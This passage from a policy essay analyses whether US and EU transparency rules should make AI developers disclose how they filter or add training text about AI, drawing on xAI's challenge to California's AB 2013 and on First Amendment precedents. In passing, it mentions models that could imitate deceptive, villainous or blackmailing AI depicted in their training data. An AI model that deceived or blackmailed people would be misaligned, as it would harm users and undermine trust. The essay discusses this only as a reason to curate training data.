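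The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a sign that at least one judge takes xAI's argument seriously. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Its ruling may settle only whether to block the law for now, since Bernal has not yet decided the case itself.

The reasoning could still have wide effects. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a ruling that strict scrutiny applies would threaten AI laws in New York and Illinois as well as California. Its interviewees expect California to win. A victory for xAI on vagueness or trade secrets would probably do less damage elsewhere.

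The Supreme Court may also review the Oregon decision. Scherer (2026) reports in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* that the drug companies have asked for that review, and that on 22 June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its views. If the Court ruled for the companies, Bernal's ruling would lose its main support, although California could still rely on older decisions about product warnings.

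The trade secret claim depends partly on what a company could reasonably expect. In 1984 the Supreme Court found that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing secrets it had explicitly promised to keep. California never made AI developers such a promise, and it argues that xAI should have expected regulation. xAI replies that this reasoning would leave no secret safe in any industry that a state might one day regulate. It cites a 2002 decision by another appeals court that protected tobacco companies from having to reveal their ingredients.

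### Two precedents about contested subjects

The closest precedent for a question about stance involves another of Elon Musk's companies. In 2022 California passed AB 587, which required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they moderate content. They had to state whether they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference and, if so, give the definitions and the number of posts they had flagged and removed in each category. Companies that left out required information faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

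A lower court considered these reports factual and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in September 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), the judges held that the reports would force each company to "reveal its policy opinion about contentious issues". They applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting requirement probably failed it. Even a company with no definition of hate speech had to report that it had none.

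The judges didn't decide whether California could require companies to publish their terms of service or explain how they enforce them if the law named no categories. As Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology stresses, they accepted that a platform's existing policies may be commercial speech. They objected to the state choosing the controversial categories and making companies describe their policies in those terms.

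The Ninth Circuit drew a similar line in a case about two climate laws on 9 November 2026, nine days before it heard xAI's appeal. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that California may, for now, require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The state probably can't make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, which the judges considered too remote from the company's own business. The judges also found that the second law, on climate-related financial risks, probably violated the First Amendment because it required "subjective ideological assessments".

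| What companies had to report | Ninth Circuit's view |
|---|---|
| Drug prices and the reasons for them | Commercial speech; law upheld |
| How they define and moderate hate speech, disinformation and similar content | Not commercial speech; probably unconstitutional |
| Their own greenhouse gas emissions | Commercial speech; probably constitutional |
| Emissions of suppliers and customers | Not commercial speech; probably unconstitutional |
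| Risks that climate change poses to their business | Not commercial speech; probably unconstitutional |
| Training data for AI systems | Undecided |

### Would a question about stance be harder to defend?

A California law that asked developers whether they had removed text critical of AI would look a lot like AB 587. The state would be choosing a contested subject, and developers would have to describe their filters in the state's terms. Reasonable people disagree about whether a gloomy essay on AI is criticism, alarmism or sober forecasting, so a developer that labels it "critical" has taken a position.

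Any answer about curation would also attract criticism. A developer that admitted removing warnings about AI would be accused of whitewashing, and one that kept them could be blamed if its model imitated the AI villains they describe. The judges in *X Corp.* noted that platforms have the same problem, because they anger some users however they moderate.

Asking developers which portrayals of AI they prefer would weaken the defence of the existing law, AB 2013. xAI claims that AB 2013 is partly an attempt to police bias, which would make the law political. LawAI answers that developers have to report only the sources and technical characteristics of their data, not bias or their measures against it. California couldn't give that answer if the law also asked about preferred portrayals.

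On the other hand, a statement about filtering describes the developer's own actions. "We removed pages that show AI systems deceiving people, 0.2% of the text" is either true or false, and it doesn't commit the company to a view on whether AI is dangerous. A question about curation may be legally safer than one about sources, because the judges in the climate case objected to reports about what other businesses did, and the developer alone decides what its filter removes.

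A law could also require developers to explain why they used a filter. The Oregon law requires drug companies to justify their prices, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it. Labels on over-the-counter medicine in the United States list each active ingredient with its amount and purpose. If stories about honest AI systems change how a chatbot behaves, they are more like an active ingredient than a political opinion. Supporters of California's law have made a similar argument. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology wants the public to know whether developers chose their data to prevent suicidal thoughts and "AI psychosis".

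The comparison with medicine depends on evidence that text about AI in the training data affects a model's behavior. The experiment by Tice and colleagues provides some, but their models were small, and OpenAI found weaker effects in a larger model. A state defending a question about curation would need to show that the answer was useful to people choosing a chatbot, and xAI would argue that it only satisfied curiosity.

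A developer could also argue that choosing training text is an editorial act, like choosing articles for a magazine. But unlike magazine readers, a chatbot's users don't see the selected text, only what the model writes, so the training text looks more like part of a manufacturing process. The editorial argument is stronger for a company that selects text to give its chatbot a point of view than for one that selects text to stop it from blackmailing people. Courts haven't settled the question.

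A question about a developer's stance would be harder to defend on free speech grounds than a question about sources, because the state would have to pick a sensitive subject and justify the choice. It would be easier to defend against trade secret objections, because a rival can use a list of sources to collect the same data but could copy little from learning that a developer dislikes stories in which robots lie. How defensible the question is also depends heavily on whether the state supplies the categories or lets developers use their own.

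### A draft question for each law

For the EU template, the Commission could add a field like this:

> Did you remove, repeat, select or generate training text because of how it depicts AI systems? (Yes/No) If yes, which depictions did you use more or less of, and why? At each stage of training, how much of the text did this affect: less than 0.01%, 0.01% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, or more than 1%?

California's version should concentrate on the product, since the state's case rests on helping people choose between products. It could be a thirteenth topic:

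> The developer should state whether it removed, repeated, selected or generated text depicting AI systems to change how its own system behaves or what that system tells users about AI. If it did, it should describe in its own words the depictions it used more or less of, the approximate share of training text affected at each stage, and the intended effect.

Both drafts cover all four facts. They include separate questions for each stage, because the same amount of text matters more in a smaller stage, and they also cover repetition. The next table gives the true answers for the companies discussed so far.

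| Company | True answer |
|---|---|
| The deleter | Yes. Less text showing AI as hostile, 1% of the total, so that the model doesn't imitate it |
| The storyteller | Yes. More stories about trustworthy AI systems, about 1%, so that the model behaves like them |
| A developer that uses favourable text five times | Yes. More favourable text, with the repeats making up about 1%, and the reason |
| Anthropic, judging by its blog post | Yes. More text about AIs that live up to its constitution, to improve Claude's behavior; the share is unpublished |
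| The company whose quality filter tilted the balance by accident | No |

### How well would the drafts work?

Stance is hard to define, and a regulator that tried would face years of dispute over mixed cases, such as novels with both a loyal computer and a murderous one. The drafts avoid this by having developers report their own rule. Anyone who filters text by how it depicts AI must already have one, whether a list of word pairs or instructions for a classifier. The answers won't be comparable, however. One developer might report removing "deceptive AI" and another "negative sentiment about technology", and readers couldn't tell which filter was stricter. They would still learn far more than they can now. In California, letting developers choose the words is also the best protection against the requirement being blocked on First Amendment grounds, as parts of AB 587 were.

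The last row of the table is a bigger problem, because a company can truthfully answer "no" even if its quality filter has shifted the balance between hostile and favourable text. The Commission could ask developers to report any such shift they have measured, but that would reward companies for not measuring. Requiring every developer to measure needn't cost much, but the Commission would then need an official definition of hostile and favourable text after all, and a similar rule in California would invite a challenge based on *X Corp.* It is probably better to keep the question about intent and leave accidental shifts to researchers who can study public filters.

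Trade secrets are a weaker objection than developers suggest. Developers wouldn't have to name any website, dataset or supplier, and they would give amounts only as broad ranges. The general method is already public, because Tice and colleagues released their documents and Anthropic published some of its prompts. A rival could still learn something from the stage at which a company adds its stories, since timing made a large difference in the experiment. If the Commission found this too sensitive, it could have developers report the stages only to the AI Office and publish the largest share from any stage. Readers would lose some detail but could still see whether the curation was substantial.

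Companies have shown that they can answer almost any open-ended question on a form with "quality and safety". A yes-or-no question about one kind of text would be harder to evade. The Commission should offer no third option, because an answer such as "may have" wouldn't tell readers whether a company had removed stories about AI. A vague description after "yes", such as "we reduced harmful portrayals", would still reveal that the developer singled out text about AI and roughly which way its curation leaned. Developers might also answer "yes" out of caution because their post-training chats show a polite assistant. Telling them to leave out ordinary examples of a chatbot answering users would prevent most of these answers, though the boundary would remain fuzzy.

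The hardest objection to answer is that if the laws asked about curation, the public couldn't check what developers said, even by testing the model. In the EU, the AI Office could compare a developer's statement with its confidential documentation and ask for the filter code if the two didn't match. California has no such documentation, so its Attorney General would depend on an investigation or a whistleblower.

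Asking developers directly about curation would still be useful, even though nobody could routinely check their answers. At present, a developer can hide all its curation of text about AI without writing anything untrue. If developers were asked directly, hiding it would require a false statement that several employees could recognize as false. Companies are more careful about lying than about leaving things out, partly because regulators can punish lies more easily.

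Asking developers about curation could also discourage a useful safety measure. A company might drop stories about honest AI systems from its training data rather than explain them to hostile journalists. Anthropic published its method without being asked, so disclosure is evidently tolerable, at least for a company that wants a reputation for safety. A developer that filtered out criticism of its own industry would have more to fear from disclosure, and readers would have more reason to want it.

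### Where a change could come from

The EU has the easier route because the template isn't part of the AI Act, so the European Commission can revise it without asking Parliament to change the law. In the notice, the Commission says it will monitor how the template works and review it where necessary, in light of practical experience and new technology. It can now draw on about 80 published summaries and the example of a leading developer that trains on AI stories but doesn't mention them in its filings.

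The Act requires a summary only of the content "used for training", and a deleted page wasn't used. But the template already includes questions about how developers selected parts of large public datasets and what they did to remove illegal content. Their reasons for leaving out some text about AI would likewise explain the content that remained.

More modestly, the Commission could issue guidance on the existing question about selection, stating that a developer's "general approach" to choosing parts of Common Crawl includes any filter based on viewpoint or on how a text depicts AI. Developers wouldn't need a new form, but this guidance wouldn't cover repetition or synthetic text.

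The Dublin researchers recommend that other developers follow the Apertus summary. This would improve the filings as a whole, but it wouldn't reveal how developers curate their training data. If the Commission added a question about curation, the researchers would also need to change their scoring.

To ask about curation, California's Legislature would have to amend AB 2013, and it is unlikely to do so before the Ninth Circuit rules. The state's other recent bill on training data, AB 412, concerned copyright. The version the Assembly passed in 2025 would have required developers to document the copyrighted works they used and answer rights holders who asked about their own. A novelist could have found out whether a model was trained on her novel about robots, but not whether the developer had excluded it because of its gloomy ending.

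Federal opposition may also make it harder for states to ask about curation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A new California question about how developers treat portrayals of AI would be an obvious candidate.

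Yet the same administration wants to know about ideological choices in the models it buys. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, says that developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, specifications and evaluations. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that tells agencies to request summaries of the training process and lets them seek more detail about pretraining and post-training.

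An agency could use that guidance to ask whether a vendor had filtered text about AI based on its stance toward AI. Free speech is less of an obstacle here, because a company that doesn't want to answer can decline to sell to the government. But the order was written with disputes about race and gender in mind, and an official would have to decide that a preference for text depicting AI as friendly counts as an ideological judgment. The agency would receive the answer but has no general duty to publish it.
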